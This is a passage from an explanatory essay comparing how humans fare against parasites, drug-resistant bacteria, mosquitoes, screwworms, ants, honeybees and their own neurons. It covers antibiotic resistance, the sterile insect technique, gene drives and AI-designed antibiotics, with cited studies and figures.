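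Other laboratories have also found that infected rodents lose some of their fear, but they disagree about how specific the effect is to cats. Madlaina Boillat and colleagues (2020) found that infected mice were less anxious in general and lost their caution towards the smells of other animals as well as cats. Mice with more brain inflammation showed larger changes. That looks more like the result of damage than a precise adaptation for reaching cats, although selection could favour damage that helped the parasite reach them. It is also unclear whether cats in the wild are more likely to catch infected rodents than uninfected ones. The best field evidence comes from hyenas in Kenya. Eben Gering and colleagues (2021) found that infected cubs went closer to lions than uninfected cubs did, and that lions were more likely to kill them.

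The evidence is stronger on how *Toxoplasma* counters the mouse immune system. Mice have a family of proteins that attack the parasite inside their cells, and the parasite secretes its own proteins to disable them. *Co-evolution* reports that variation in two of the parasite's genes explains almost all of the difference in how deadly its main strains are to mice.

Perhaps a quarter or more of the world's people carry *Toxoplasma*. Studies have linked the infection to schizophrenia, traffic accidents and changes in personality, but almost all of them are correlational, and people who catch the parasite may differ in other ways, such as income, diet or contact with soil. Karen Sugden and colleagues (2016) tested members of a group followed since birth in Dunedin, New Zealand, and found that infection had little or no association with mental illness, poor impulse control, personality or cognitive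 ability. Cats almost never eat people, so even if some of the links prove causal, changing human behaviour would not help the parasite today. Such changes would more likely be a side effect of a trait the parasite evolved in other hosts.

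## Bacteria and antibiotic resistance

The smallpox vaccine worked throughout the eradication campaign because the virus hardly changed, but bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics, the drugs that kill them or stop them growing. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill microbes would make them resistant. By 1948, more than half the strains of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common skin bacterium, in one London hospital were resistant to penicillin.

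### How a population becomes resistant

An antibiotic interferes with something that a bacterium needs and that human cells lack or make differently. Penicillin blocks the enzymes that build the bacterium's cell wall, so growing cells burst. Trimethoprim blocks an enzyme that bacteria use to process folate, which they need to make DNA. A bacterium can resist by pumping the drug out, breaking it down, or altering the target enzyme so that the drug no longer fits.

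The first step toward resistance is mutation, which happens whether or not a drug is present. Joshua and Esther Lederberg demonstrated this in 1952. They grew colonies of *E. coli* on a plate without drugs, then used velvet to transfer the pattern of colonies to plates containing streptomycin. The few colonies that survived appeared in the same places on each plate. At those places on the original plate, the Lederbergs found resistant cells that had never been exposed to streptomycin.

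The second step is selection. The drug kills the susceptible cells and leaves their food and space to the resistant ones, which multiply.

Bacteria can also acquire resistance from one another. Many carry plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A cell with a suitable plasmid grows a thin tube that attaches to a neighbour and pulls the two cells together. An enzyme cuts one strand of the plasmid, and that strand passes into the neighbour. Each cell then rebuilds the missing strand, so both have a complete plasmid and can pass it on. Viruses also carry genes between bacteria, and some bacteria take up DNA from dead cells.

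Plasmids can cross between species, and an essay on Project Syndicate singles this out as the most dangerous part of microbial evolution. Blind search cannot pass through a harmful change to reach a useful one, but a bacterium that receives a finished gene on a plasmid can skip every intermediate stage. Many resistance genes are ancient, because soil microbes were making antibiotics long before people were, and researchers have recovered resistance genes from 30,000-year-old permafrost.

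The same essay exaggerates how fast microbes evolve when it claims that a year for them surpasses the ages that mammals took to evolve. At twenty minutes per generation, microbes go through about 26,000 generations in a year, while mammals have had tens of millions of generations.

### Why one drug fails and two can work

Suppose that one cell in 100 million happens to resist a drug, and that an infection contains 10 billion cells. The expected number of resistant cells before treatment starts is

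$$10^{10} \times 10^{-8} = 100$$

The drug kills nearly all the bacteria, and the patient feels better. But if the immune system doesn't kill the remaining 100 cells, they can restore the original population in about 27 doublings, and every cell will be resistant.

Now add a second drug. If resistance to it is equally rare and independent of resistance to the first, the expected number of cells that resist both is

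$$10^{10} \times 10^{-8} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-6}$$

One patient in a million would have a cell that resists both drugs. To cure the patient, however, the doctor must give the two drugs together. If the doctor gives the first alone and waits for it to fail, the infection grows back to 10 billion cells that all resist it, and about 100 of those will also resist the second drug. The second drug then fails too, although the bacteria have not become more intelligent.

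Tuberculosis doctors learned from experience that combining drugs makes resistance less likely. In a trial that Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1950, resistance to streptomycin emerged in about two-thirds of the patients who took it alone, but in only about a tenth of those who also took a second drug. The standard treatment today begins with four drugs for two months and continues with two of them for another four months.

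The calculation depends on independence, which can fail in several ways:

- One mutation may protect against several drugs, for example by making the cell pump out many kinds of chemical.
- A single plasmid may carry several resistance genes. If one cell in 100 million has a plasmid that defeats both drugs, the infection contains 100 doubly resistant cells, as if there were only one drug.
- Some cells, called mutators, copy their DNA carelessly and are more likely to have both mutations. If one cell in a hundred were a mutator, and each kind of resistance were a hundred times more common among mutators, the expected number would rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand.
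- The drugs may not act at the same time. A patient may stop taking one of them, or one may reach a part of the lung that the other doesn't.

Patients can also catch a strain that is already resistant. Tuberculosis that resists the two most important drugs is now one of the fastest-growing causes of death from antibiotic resistance. Planned treatment with several drugs at once prevented the resistance that develops against a single drug, but only where health services could keep patients on every drug for months.

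### The MEGA-plate

The best-known demonstration of evolving resistance used an acrylic dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide. Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, called it the Microbial Evolution and Growth Arena, or MEGA-plate. They filled it with bands of black agar, a nutrient jelly, and covered them with a softer layer through which *E. coli* could swim. The outermost bands held no antibiotic, and the concentration rose tenfold from band to band towards the middle.

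| Drug | Concentrations, as multiples of the lowest dose that stops ordinary *E. coli* | Days to spread through the strongest band |
|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim | 0, 3, 30, 300, 3,000 | 10 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0, 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 | 12 |

The bacteria spread until they reached a concentration at which they could not grow. Later, a mutant appeared at the edge and spread into the next band, where the process repeated. Bacteria from the trimethoprim plate's strongest band tolerated 10,000 times as much of the drug as their ancestors, and the increase for ciprofloxacin was 100,000-fold. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* (2024) reports a similar result with ampicillin. *E. coli* reached the highest dose within nine days, and its resistance rose more than 400-fold.

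Part of the MEGA-plate experiment is evidence against the claim it is often cited to prove, that bacteria always win. When Baym and colleagues placed the drug-free band directly beside the band with the most antibiotic, the bacteria never got across. Partly resistant mutants appeared where the drug had seeped over the boundary, but they did not advance. The bacteria got through only when the experimenters added a band of intermediate strength, and they were slower when that band was very strong.

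The plate also shows how wasteful the bacteria's search for resistance is. Some of the most resistant mutants arose behind the advancing front, where their relatives had already used up the food, and were trapped there. When the researchers moved some of them ahead of the front, these mutants grew where the front could not. Mutators, which are strains with unusually high mutation rates, appeared at least six times but reached the highest antibiotic concentration at roughly the same time as the other bacteria, so mutating faster gave them no obvious advantage.

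A dish is an imperfect model of a patient. The experiment favoured the bacteria because the dish has no immune system and Baym and colleagues used only one drug at a time. On the other hand, *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* (2025), which describes a smaller version of the plate, notes that its design captured only mutations in the chromosome. It missed the transfer of genes between bacteria, which matters a great deal in hospitals.

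### The toll

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 4.71 million people died of drug-resistant bacterial infections in 2021. This total includes 1.14 million deaths caused by the resistance itself, meaning that those people would have lived if their infections had responded to the drugs. News reports sometimes add the two figures together by mistake.

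| | 1990 | 2021 | 2050 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths caused by resistance | 1.06 million | 1.14 million | 1.91 million |
| The same, per 100,000 people | 19.8 | 14.5 | 20.4 |
| The same, children under five only | 488,000 | 193,000 | 103,000 |
| Deaths involving a resistant infection | 4.78 million | 4.71 million | 8.22 million |

The forecast totals 39 million deaths caused by resistance between 2025 and 2050. Most of the predicted rise comes from population growth, especially growth in the number of old people. If the age structure stayed constant, the death rate would fall slightly. All these figures come from statistical models, which include estimates for countries without data. The pandemic probably made 2021 an unusually low year.

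The World Health Organization (WHO) tracks how common antibiotic resistance is. Its *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* draws on more than 23 million infections from 104 countries. In 2023, about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections was resistant, ranging from one in eleven in the Western Pacific to almost one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance increased in 40 percent of the bacterium-drug pairs for which WHO could measure a global trend.

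The worst figures may be somewhat too high. Countries with little testing reported more resistance, and WHO notes that their samples often come from a few large hospitals, which see the sickest patients and those whose earlier treatment failed. Resistance can also fall. The share of *S. aureus* infections that resist methicillin, a relative of penicillin, fell by about 2.5 percent a year.

The 2023 figures were still WHO's latest global data in mid-November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns*. Newer European figures are mixed. allAfrica's *Patients Running Out of Options As Antibiotics Stop Working Against Common Infections* (2026) reports that infections with resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, rose by an estimated 72 percent between 2019 and 2025. Bloodstream infections with resistant *Acinetobacter*,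 another hospital bacterium, almost halved from their pandemic peak.

### Why there are so few new antibiotics

Some of the difficulty is biological, because it is hard to kill bacteria inside a person without harming the person. Jon Stokes, who develops antibiotics at McMaster University in Canada, remarks in Technology Networks' *From Algorithms to Antimicrobials* that bleach and fire also kill bacteria. A drug has to dissolve in the body, spare human cells and clear from the body once it has worked. Gram-negative bacteria, which include *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, have an extra outer membrane that keeps many chemicals out. Decades ago, researchers found most of the useful antibiotics that soil microbes make, and Naghavi and colleagues note that most drugs in late development are variations on existing families. Bacteria that resist one drug in a family often resist the others, and resistance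 to a new drug often appears before it goes on sale.

New antibiotics would be hard to profit from even if the chemistry were easy. Patients take an antibiotic for a week or two, whereas they may take a blood-pressure pill for decades. Doctors also try to save a new antibiotic for infections that nothing else can treat, which is good medical practice but keeps sales low. The American company Achaogen got approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. England's health service has tried to address this by paying some manufacturers a fixed annual fee, regardless of how much of the drug its doctors use.

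Governments could pay for more drug development, prevent more infections and curb the use of antibiotics on farms, but progress has been slow. The Straits Times reports that nearly nine in ten countries had a national plan against resistance in 2026, but only 42 of the 183 surveyed had one that was funded, in operation and monitored. Many doctors prescribe without knowing which drug will work because they have no laboratory that can test for it. According to WHO, only 1.3 percent of clinical laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa are set up to test for bacteria.

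Much of the trouble with antibiotic resistance comes from how people organise themselves. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care and access to existing antibiotics would prevent 92 million deaths by 2050, while a steady supply of new drugs for Gram-negative infections would prevent 11 million. The comparison overstates the advantage of better care, because the 92 million includes deaths from infections that were never resistant. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a lack of new science is not the main problem.

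### Antibiotics designed with AI

Several groups have recently used AI to design antibiotics, but most of the results have got no further than mice.

In August 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced two compounds, NG1 for drug-resistant gonorrhoea and DN1 for methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*. The team's AI models produced more than 36 million candidate molecules, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* (2026). Seven of the 24 compounds tested in the laboratory were active. NG1 and DN1 both cleared infections in mice, but eWeek's *MIT's Antibiotics Breakthrough* describes them as years away from patients.

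Stokes's group published its own candidate, synthecin, in April 2026. The group's model assembles molecules from a set of about 150,000 chemical building blocks and favours molecules likely to dissolve in water, a property earlier versions did not account for. The group picked synthecin from 79 proposals, made it into a cream and used it to control a drug-resistant wound infection in mice. A team at Houston Methodist used AI to find a short protein fragment that attacks resistant *S. aureus*, but Technology Networks' *AI Tool Identifies Peptides To Fight Antibiotic-Resistant Bacteria* reports only laboratory tests.

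Two other projects have given treatments to people, though neither has published results for a newly designed antibiotic. An Indian company, SCIINV Biosciences, announced that a drug it had repurposed with the help of AI was in human trials, according to The Hans India's *SCIINV develops first AI-driven anti-microbial candidate* (2026). In California, the startup Radical Numerics gave one seriously ill patient AI-designed phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, but has not disclosed the outcome. Michael Baym, of the MEGA-plate experiment, said his impulse was "to be skeptical", as The Week's *Scientists have deployed an AI-designed virus* reports.

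Faster design helps with the search for molecules, but trials still take years and antibiotics still sell badly. Bacteria will also adapt to any new drug. Two new antibiotics for gonorrhoea recently won approval, the first new classes for the disease in over thirty years. Melis Anahtar, a physician who worked on the MIT compounds, says in Technology Networks' *AI Identifies New Compounds To Combat Drug-Resistant Gonorrhea* that significant resistance is "nearly guaranteed" if doctors use the two drugs widely. In the past, resistance has taken five to ten years to develop.

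AI might help more by supplying several unrelated drugs at once. If a single new drug is used alone against a large infection, a hundred of the bacterial cells will probably be resistant to it. Doctors can give two drugs that work in different ways together from the start, before bacteria have adapted to either.

### Whether people are winning anyway

Most people care about whether they or their children die of an infection, not whether bacteria evolve, and by that measure the twentieth century went very well. Gregory Armstrong and colleagues found in 1999 that US deaths from infectious disease, including viral disease, fell from about 800 per 100,000 people in 1900 to fewer than 40 in 1980. On this view, it is odd to describe people as stuck in a race against bacteria that they can't win.

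Antibiotics caused only part of the American decline. About two-thirds of it came before the first modern antibacterial drugs spread in the late 1930s, thanks to cleaner water, better food and less crowded housing. The decline was fastest over the next fifteen years, when the drugs were new and bacteria had barely adapted to them. More recently, deaths from resistant infections have fallen among young children, even though a larger share of their infections is now resistant. Naghavi and colleagues attribute much of this fall to vaccines and sanitation.

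People have done best against bacteria where they avoided an evolutionary race with them. An antibiotic strongly selects for the traits that defeat it, so it tends to work only temporarily. A pipe that keeps sewage out of drinking water works whichever resistance genes the bacteria in the sewage carry. Sanitation is a success for human intelligence, because people had to reason carefully to work out that dirty water spreads cholera, and no lineage of bacteria can reason its way to a countermeasure.

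Humans do not control bacteria as species, however. Bacterial infections still killed roughly 8.9 million people in 2019, and *S. aureus* is in no danger of extinction. It may not have lost anything, since it lives harmlessly in the noses of perhaps a third of all people, and the human population is about five times as large as it was in 1900. A bacterial lineage persists by reproducing, and killing the host often hinders that. Humans and *S. aureus* can therefore both do well at once, which is easy to miss when counting wins and losses.

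The gains are also less secure than the long decline makes them look. Clean water can't replace the antibiotics that surgeons rely on to prevent infection after operations, or that cancer doctors rely on when chemotherapy suppresses a patient's immune system.

### The bacteria people need

The human body contains about as many bacterial cells as human ones, tens of trillions of each, and most of the bacteria live in the large intestine. They break down plant fibre that human enzymes can't digest and release small fatty acids, one of which is the main fuel for the cells lining the colon. They also make some vitamins, help the immune system develop normally and take up space and food that more dangerous microbes could use. In return they get warmth and a steady supply of food. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species mutualism.

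Human milk contains sugars that babies can't digest but certain gut bacteria can. These bacteria flourish in breastfed infants, so the milk feeds the bacteria as well as the child. The Project Syndicate essay even treats the body's microbes as part of the body, and argues that medicine has spent too much effort on how microbes do harm and too little on how they live with their hosts.

The claim that people depend on bacteria needs some qualification, because laboratory mice can live without any. But their keepers have to house them in sterile isolators and give them extra vitamins, and the mice have weak immune systems. People could not stay free of bacteria in an ordinary town.

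A single species can also both coexist with humans and harm them. Most *E. coli* in the gut are harmless, but the species is a leading cause of death from resistant infections, usually after it gets into the urinary tract or the blood. Harmless strains can carry resistance plasmids and pass them to dangerous ones.

Most antibiotics kill helpful bacteria as well as harmful ones. Antibiotics taken for a chest infection also kill many gut bacteria. This sometimes lets *Clostridioides difficile*, which many antibiotics don't kill, multiply and inflame the colon. More antibiotics often clear it only for a while. In a Dutch trial published in 2013, Els van Nood and colleagues instead gave patients with recurrent infections a solution of a healthy donor's faeces, which restored the missing bacteria. One infusion cured 13 of 16 patients, compared with 4 of 13 who received only the standard antibiotic.

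## Insects that people fight and ants that people ignore

Insects have brains, unlike bacteria, but very small ones. A malaria mosquito has roughly 220,000 neurons, about as many as an ant, and even a honeybee has only a tiny fraction as many as a person. The intelligence gap between insects and people is therefore enormous and about the same in every case below, but the outcomes differ widely. People have fought malaria mosquitoes for more than a century without getting rid of them. They eliminated the screwworm, a flesh-eating fly, from North and Central America, but it has since come back. They ignore nearly all ants, and they keep about 100 million hives of honeybees.

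### Malaria mosquitoes

Malaria parasites need both a person and a female *Anopheles* mosquito. The mosquito swallows them with an infected person's blood, and they take roughly twelve days to multiply and reach her salivary glands. If 90 percent of mosquitoes survive each day, about 28 percent live for twelve days, but if only 80 percent survive each day, about 7 percent do. An insecticide can therefore cut malaria sharply while leaving many mosquitoes alive.

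This helps explain why insecticide-treated bed nets worked so well. Samir Bhatt and colleagues estimated in 2015 that nets accounted for about two-thirds of the 663 million malaria cases that control measures had prevented in Africa since 2000. But for years nearly every net relied on one family of insecticides, the pyrethroids, which hold open channels in an insect's nerve cells so that the nerves fire uncontrollably.

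Resistance to pyrethroids spreads by selection, as antibiotic resistance does. Some resistant mosquitoes have a mutation that changes the shape of a channel in their nerve cells, so the insecticide binds poorly. Others make more of the enzymes that break it down, or have a thicker outer shell that lets less of it in. Some populations have shifted to biting outdoors or early in the evening, when people are not under their nets. Farmers probably increased resistance by spraying pyrethroids on fields where mosquito larvae grow in puddles.

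Between 2020 and 2024, 48 of the 53 countries that looked for pyrethroid resistance confirmed it, according to WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025*. That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because resistant mosquitoes at a single site are enough to put a country on the list, and an intact net still keeps them off the person inside. Manufacturers have also added second chemicals to nets. One of them, piperonyl butoxide, blocks the enzymes that break pyrethroids down. Another, chlorfenapyr, does little harm until the mosquito's own enzymes convert it into a poison, and those enzymes belong to the same family that protects mosquitoes from pyrethroids. In a Tanzanian trial published in 2022, Jacklin Mosha and colleagues found 44 percent fewer malaria cases over two years among children who had chlorfenapyr nets than among those with ordinary ones. Nets with a second chemical rose from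 10 percent of shipments to sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 to 84 percent in 2024. WHO still expects further resistance, and allAfrica's *World Malaria Day* describes how health authorities monitor mosquitoes so that they can switch insecticides in time.

Malaria still caused 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. Cases rose from 59 per 1,000 people at risk in 2015 to 64 in 2024, although the death rate fell slightly. Mosquito evolution is only part of the cause. In 2024, only 47 percent of people at risk in sub-Saharan Africa slept under a treated net, and malaria programmes worldwide had 42 percent of the money that WHO's strategy required. WHO also blames conflict and weak health services.

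People have even eradicated one of the main African malaria mosquitoes from places it had invaded. *Anopheles gambiae*, or a close relative that nobody could then distinguish from it, reached north-eastern Brazil around 1930 and caused a disastrous epidemic in 1938. Fred Soper of the Rockefeller Foundation then led thousands of workers who poisoned its breeding pools and sprayed houses, and by the end of 1940 they could find no more of it. In Brazil the mosquito occupied a limited, mostly dry region, and no more were arriving from Africa. Its African range covers much of the continent, and mosquitoes from neighbouring districts soon repopulate any district that is cleared.

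Most countries that eliminated malaria did so without eliminating their mosquitoes. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* recounts that the United States eliminated the disease in the early 1950s. *Anopheles* mosquitoes still live there. Drained land, window screens and prompt treatment stopped malaria from spreading from one person to the next, and people lost interest in the insect once it stopped making them ill.

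### The screwworm and the sterile insect technique

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the open wounds of warm-blooded animals. The larvae eat living flesh, and the growing wound attracts more flies. A fully grown cow can die within two weeks. Potter (2026) explains in *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* that people exploited the fact that the female mates only once. If her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch.

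Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), proposed raising flies in factories, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them in huge numbers. This is the sterile insect technique. His calculation began with 1 million wild females, as many wild males, and 2 million sterile males released in every generation:

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Females that mate with a wild male | Females in the next generation |
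|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 in 3 | 333,333 |
| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 1 in 7 | 47,619 |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 1 in 43 | 1,107 |
| 4 | 1,107 | 1,806 | 1 in 1,807 | fewer than 1 |

The number of sterile males in each release stays the same while the wild population shrinks, so each release cuts the population by a larger fraction than the one before. By contrast, an insecticide that kills 90 percent of flies each time reduces a million flies to 100,000, then 10,000, then 1,000. Each spraying costs the same but kills fewer flies, and the survivors are more likely to be resistant.

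The calculation assumes that a sterile male is as good at finding a mate as a wild one and that no fertile flies arrive from outside. It also assumes that, without the releases, each female would leave exactly one daughter who survives to breed. Without this last assumption, the rule is

$$F_{t+1} = R \, F_t \times \frac{F_t}{F_t + S}$$

where $F_t$ is the number of wild females in generation $t$, $S$ is the number of sterile males and $R$ is the number of surviving daughters that a fertile mating produces. The population shrinks only if $S$ is greater than $(R - 1)F_t$. If $R$ is 5, as it might be in a warm, wet season, then 2 million sterile males are too few and the population grows to about 1.7 million females. The campaign would need more than 4 million sterile males per generation merely to start a decline, so it pays to begin when cold or treatment of wounds has already made flies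 scarce.

Releases on two islands showed how much immigration matters. On Sanibel Island, just off Florida, releases in the early 1950s suppressed the fly but couldn't eliminate it, because fertile females kept crossing from the mainland. On Curaçao, about 65 kilometres from Venezuela, releases in 1954 eliminated it within months.

The United States declared the fly eradicated in 1966, but more kept arriving from Mexico, and there were tens of thousands of cases in 1972 alone. The two governments extended the campaign south, and Mexico was free of the fly by 1991 and Panama by 2006. The campaign stopped at the Darién, the narrow, forested land between Panama and Colombia, because the border there is only about a tenth as long as the US-Mexico border. From then on, aircraft dropped sterile flies over eastern Panama every week to stop the South American population from spreading north.

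That barrier failed around 2023. Panama's recorded cases jumped from about 25 a year to more than 6,500. The fly moved through Central America, reached Mexico in late 2024 and appeared in a Texas calf on 3 June 2026. By 29 November, KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) counted 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Of these, 104 dated from November, after a lull in August and September described in KEDT's *New World screwworm cases surge to 79* (2026). Only two were wild animals, both elk, probably because wild animals are inspected less often.

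The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization blames increased movement of animals, illegal livestock trading, environmental pressures and gaps in surveillance and response, KEDT reports. None of these is an adaptation by the fly. The fly can extend its range without a truck, since Potter quotes an account of it spreading north from Mexico and southern Texas every spring before the campaign. This contradicts the US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, who said that the flies "do not fly to new areas on their own", according to Texas Public Radio's *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread* (2026). Infested cattle on trucks do explain long jumps well, and two of the first four Texas cases were hundreds of miles apart, according to KERA News' *Two more Texas screwworm infections found in animals far apart, USDA says* (2026).

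Too few sterile flies were also available for a quick response. A factory in southern Mexico once made up to 500 million a week, but it closed after the barrier moved to Panama. In June 2026, aircraft were releasing only about 4 million a week near the US–Mexico border, and a Texas factory designed to produce 300 million a week will not open until autumn 2027. USDA wants to use an engineered strain whose females die as embryos, so that a factory raises only males. Reason's *Flesh-Eating Screwworms Are Back. Gene Drives Could Stop Them for Good* (2026) says this would double the output of useful flies, and Gulf News' *Why scientists are releasing more flies* reports that the strain was still awaiting field trials in July.

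Insects can evolve a defence even against sterile mates. During a campaign against the melon fly on Okinawa, Japanese researchers found wild females that had become reluctant to mate with the sterile, factory-reared males. The campaign still succeeded after larger releases of these males.

### Ants

Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants on Earth, or 2.5 million for each person. People ignore most of them. A householder puts down poison when ants get into the kitchen, and a builder digs through any nests under a new road, usually without noticing. Ants otherwise take little that people want, and hunting them down would be expensive and pointless.

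People stop ignoring a species when it causes serious trouble. The red imported fire ant, which has a painful sting and damages crops and electrical equipment, reached Alabama from South America in the 1930s. From 1957 the US government spread insecticides over millions of acres to eradicate it. The insecticides killed birds, fish and native ants, but the fire ant kept spreading, partly because it recolonised the treated land faster than its competitors. New Zealand had more success in 2001, when officials found a single nest at Auckland airport, destroyed it and spent two years checking for others. The US campaign used similar tools against a similar ant but started about twenty years after the ant arrived.

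People who ignore ants can still harm them by taking over their land. Carsten Brühl and Thomas Eltz (2010) compared oil palm plantations in Malaysian Borneo with nearby forest and found only about 5 percent of the forest's ground-dwelling ant species in the plantations. In Fiji, Cong Liu and colleagues (2025) used DNA from collected specimens to reconstruct how ant populations had changed over thousands of years. They concluded that 79 percent of the species found only in Fiji had declined, and that the declines began around the time people first arrived and sped up in the last few centuries. The method estimates past populations indirectly and can't prove why they fell, but the timing suggests that the causes were people and the farming and foreign species they brought.

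The evidence for insects in general is patchier. Roel van Klink and colleagues (2020) combined long-term surveys from 1,676 sites and estimated that land insects were declining by about 9 percent per decade, while freshwater insects were increasing by about 11 percent, perhaps because rivers had become cleaner. Most of the sites were in Europe and North America, and critics objected to how the researchers selected and combined the data. Some ants thrive around people, nesting under paving stones and eating what people drop. When people ignore an ant species, how it fares depends on what they happen to do to its habitat and whether it can live in what they build.

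### Honeybees

People keep honeybees for honey and wax, and above all to pollinate crops. Every February, American beekeepers truck more than half the country's managed colonies to California, where almond trees flower for a few weeks and yield poorly without bees.

Beekeeping depends on understanding well what bees do by themselves. Bees fill small gaps in a hive with resin and large ones with comb, but they leave gaps of about six to nine millimetres open as passages. In 1851 Lorenzo Langstroth, an American clergyman, used this fact to design a hive with hanging frames that the bees don't glue together. A keeper can lift out a frame, take the honey, look for disease and put the frame back without wrecking the nest. Keepers also replace queens, feed colonies sugar syrup and divide strong colonies in two. But a colony can leave a hive it dislikes. Keepers also can't send a bee to a particular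 flower, so they put the hives beside the crop when it blooms.

Bees get shelter, food and some treatment for disease in return, and people have carried the western honeybee from its native range in Europe, Africa and western Asia to every continent except Antarctica. Individual colonies do less well. A national survey estimated that US beekeepers lost about 56 percent of their colonies in the year to April 2025. USDA scientists found high levels of viruses in the dead colonies, along with parasitic mites that had evolved resistance to amitraz, the chemical many keepers use against them. Keepers replace dead colonies by splitting the surviving ones, which preserves the population.

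Being useful seems to help an insect mainly when someone is paid to look after it. The rusty patched bumblebee pollinates crops, but nobody owns it, and it has disappeared from most of its former range in North America.

These insects are all about equally far below people in intelligence, so the gap can't explain why people farm one, ignore another and fight two more. Conflict of interest and usefulness explain that much better, and the screwworm's return shows that the result can also depend on whether people keep up the effort. The gap still matters, because only people could have worked out that sterile flies would destroy a population. This comparison also can't show what a larger or smaller gap would do, since the gap barely changes from one insect to another.

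### Gene drives

A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Researchers insert it into one of a mosquito's paired chromosomes. The drive encodes a cutting enzyme, usually Cas9, and a guide molecule that directs the enzyme to the matching place on the other chromosome. According to *Gene-drive mosquitoes*, a 2022 commentary, the enzyme cuts that chromosome in the cells that make eggs and sperm, and the cell repairs the break by copying the intact one, including the drive. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so almost every egg or sperm does too.

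Suppose the copying never fails, the drive does its carriers no harm, and mosquitoes mate at random. If $q$ is the share of chromosomes without the drive, the share in the next generation is $q^2$, because only mosquitoes that inherited two such chromosomes can pass one on. A drive that starts on 1 percent of chromosomes is then on more than 99 percent after nine generations, which take less than a year. An ordinary gene that started at 1 percent and had no effect on survival would still be at about 1 percent. Rapid breeding helps mosquitoes evolve resistance to insecticides, but here it helps people by spreading the drive faster.

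Some drives disable a gene that females need in order to reproduce, so the population shrinks as the drive spreads. One of these wiped out *Anopheles gambiae* populations in large indoor cages within a year. Mosquitoes can still become resistant. After the drive's enzyme cuts the gene, the cell sometimes rejoins the ends in a way that alters the sequence, and the enzyme no longer recognises it. If the altered gene still works, its carriers escape the drive and outbreed the rest. Researchers therefore target sequences that hardly vary in nature, where most changes would be harmful. In *A suppression-modification gene drive for malaria control* (2025), a drive aimed at one such sequence spread to every mosquito in the test cages and weakened the population.

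Other drives leave the mosquitoes alive but make them poor carriers of malaria. In *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2025), Habtewold, Lwetoijera and colleagues gave local mosquitoes genes for two antimicrobial substances, one from a frog and one from honeybee venom. For safety, they kept the cutting enzyme in a separate strain, so the modification couldn't spread by itself. When they crossed the strains, about 94 percent of the offspring inherited the modification, compared with 48 percent in ordinary crosses. They also fed mosquitoes blood from infected children. In one experiment, parasites reached the head or thorax, where the salivary glands are, in none of 42 modified mosquitoes but in 50 of 143 ordinary ones. In another, the figures were 7 of 104 and 57 of 104. Modified females also laid fewer eggs and died sooner, which a drive would have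 to overcome. The parasite could also evolve resistance, and *Compound effector genes suppress malaria parasite infections in gene-drive population modification strains* (2026) describes strains that combine several antimalarial genes to make that less likely.

Nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito in the wild, according to *Common questions about gene drive, answered*, a March 2026 statement from Target Malaria, one of the main research groups. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* reported the same in November. Mosquitoes released in the Florida Keys carried an ordinary gene that kills female larvae and dies out after a few generations, though Reason claims they carried gene drives. In the same Reason article, entomologist Maxwell Scott estimates that a drive could eradicate screwworms with 40 times fewer males than the standard technique needs.

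Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030. Tanzania's work is also still in the laboratory, but researchers there expect a release to be possible in five to seven years, with Ukerewe Island in Lake Victoria as the pilot site, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026). Politics could delay both efforts. Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 after a small release of modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive, and later ended the project.

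A working gene drive would keep spreading even if money ran out or governments lost interest, which nets and sterile flies can't do. For the same reason, it would be hard to stop if something went wrong, and mosquitoes would carry it into countries that hadn't agreed to it. Think Global Health adds that a drive in *Anopheles gambiae* might achieve little where other species carry most of the malaria.

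## Neurons and other cells in the body

A person is further above a neuron in intelligence than above a honeybee, yet nobody can choose which of their own neurons fires next. This lack of control doesn't put the two in conflict, because a person's thinking consists largely of what their neurons do. Animals and their neurons have coexisted for more than half a billion years, across one of the widest intelligence gaps there is.

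### What one neuron computes

A neuron in the cortex receives signals from thousands of others at contacts called synapses. Most synapses are on its dendrites, the fibres that branch out from the cell. Some signals raise the voltage inside the cell and others lower it. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse that travels to thousands more neurons.

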